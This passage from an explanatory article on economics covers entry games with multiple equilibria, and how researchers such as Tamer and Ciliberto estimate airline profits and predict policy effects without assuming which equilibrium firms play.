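| **A's cost above 900** | B alone | B alone | Neither enters |

Each of the four possible outcomes fills a region of the table. The regions for "A alone" and "B alone" overlap in the middle cell, where the firms are playing chicken. Lee and Salanié note that this overlap is a problem for a researcher who records which firms enter, but not for one who records only how many.

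Suppose each firm's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000, independently of its rival's. Both firms enter in 16 per cent of markets and neither does in 1 per cent. A is certain to be the sole entrant in 29 per cent, and so is B. In the remaining 25 per cent, either firm could be the sole entrant, depending on what the firms expect. A could therefore be alone in 29 to 54 per cent of markets.

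Suppose A is the only entrant in 50 per cent of markets and B is the only entrant in 33 per cent. A might have lower costs, or the firms might have equal costs but usually expect A to enter when there is room for only one. A researcher cannot tell these explanations apart without further evidence or an assumption about equilibrium selection.

### Counting firms or assuming an order

In 1990 Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss started a line of research that models how many firms enter a market rather than which ones. When either of two firms could profit alone but both would lose money together, the game has two pure equilibria. Exactly one firm enters in each, so the model can still predict the number of entrants.

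Researchers can estimate how competition affects profits by comparing the number of firms in small and larger towns. In the entry example, a market must be 900/400 = 2.25 times as large to support two firms as to support one. If the two firms formed a perfect cartel, twice the size would be enough. The more a second firm reduces profit margins, the higher this ratio is.

This approach cannot show which firm the others expected to enter. It is also unreliable when some firms affect their rivals more than others do, because a market may then have room for either one large firm or two small ones. Even the number of entrants then depends on which equilibrium occurs.

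In his 1992 study of airlines, Steven Berry determined which firms enter by assuming an order of entry, such as the most profitable firm first. In the example, if the lower-cost firm always enters when there is room for only one, each firm is alone in 41.5 per cent of markets. If A always moves first, A is alone in 54 per cent and B in 29 per cent.

Assuming an order of entry gives a definite prediction, but assuming the wrong order distorts the estimates. If firm A is the only entrant more often than firm B just because everyone expects A to enter, a researcher who assumes that the lower-cost firm enters will wrongly conclude that A has lower costs.

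### Estimates without a selection rule

Elie Tamer showed in 2003 that researchers can learn about firms' profits without assuming which equilibrium the firms play. For example, they can look for markets where something makes firm B almost certain to stay out but does not directly affect firm A. They can then use A's decisions in those markets to infer its profit from entering alone.

Where the data contain no such markets, a researcher can still put bounds on costs. In the example, equal costs are consistent with any share from 29 to 54 per cent for A alone, so a share of 60 per cent would rule them out. Repeating this test for other cost values gives a set of possible costs rather than a single estimate.

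Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets*, applied this approach to US airlines. They did not assume which equilibrium the airlines would play, and they allowed each airline to affect its competitors' profits differently. They found that the large carriers American, Delta and United affected competitors' profits differently than Southwest and other low-cost airlines did. An airline also reduced its rivals' profits more if it had a larger presence at the airport.

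These estimates show that it matters which airline a potential entrant expects to face. A route may have room for a second airline alongside one rival but not alongside another. The estimates do not show how each airline formed its expectations, or which airline the others expected to yield.

Airlines that enter a market also choose their fares, and those that expect high demand or low costs are more likely to enter. Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer therefore estimate entry and pricing together in *Market Structure and Competition in Airline Markets* (2021). They find that ignoring the decision to enter distorts estimates of how passengers respond to fares.

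### Predicting the effects of a policy

Profit estimates do not fully determine what will happen after a policy change. Suppose a government pays B a subsidy of 100 for entering. With the costs in the example, the average number of entrants in the pure equilibria rises from 1.15 to 1.20, whichever firm enters in the middle cell.

The effect on B is less certain. B is in the market between 45 and 70 per cent of the time before the subsidy, and between 55 and 80 per cent afterwards. If B wins the same share of the middle cases as before, it is in the market 10 percentage points more often. But if the policy changes which firm everyone expects to enter, the effect could range from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 35.

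Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, developed a method for making such predictions. It accounts for four kinds of uncertainty:

- which equilibrium the firms will play
- influences on profits that researchers cannot observe
- the range of profit estimates that fit the data
- sampling error, because the data cover a limited number of markets

The method gives a range of predictions rather than a single forecast. Kline and Tamer also applied it to airlines, to study how changes in the set of carriers or in their profits would affect how many serve a market and the chance that none do. All the calculations took less than an hour on an ordinary computer with a graphics card.

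Ciliberto and Tamer estimated that repealing the Wright Amendment, a federal law that restricted flights from Dallas Love Field airport, would increase the number of markets served from the airport. Researchers can sometimes make a useful prediction like this without knowing which airline will serve each market.

### When double entry looks like mild competition

The number of entrants is also uncertain if firms may randomise. Kline and Tamer allow for this, partly because some entry games have no pure equilibrium. In one of their examples, three firms are arranged in a ring, and each finds entry profitable exactly when the next firm stays out. If the first firm enters, the third stays out, so the second enters, but then entry is unprofitable for the first.

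If the two firms in the example play the mixed equilibrium whenever their costs put them in the middle cell, both enter in a quarter of those cases and neither enters in another quarter. Across all markets, the share with two firms then rises from 16 to about 22 per cent, and the share with none from 1 to about 7 per cent.

A researcher who assumed that firms always play a pure equilibrium would misread these figures. The researcher would estimate that each firm in a two-firm market earns 472 before entry costs, instead of the true 400, to explain why so many markets have two firms. The researcher would also estimate that a firm alone earns 731, instead of 900, to explain the empty markets. The estimated loss of profit from having a rival would then be 259, about half the true 500. These estimates would still exactly match the observed shares of markets with no firm, one firm and two firms.

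Earnings after entry could reveal the error, because pairs of firms that had entered by mistake would earn too little to recover their entry costs, as Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas did. Records of each firm's forecasts before entry would be more direct evidence, and would also show whether it had misjudged its rival or the market.
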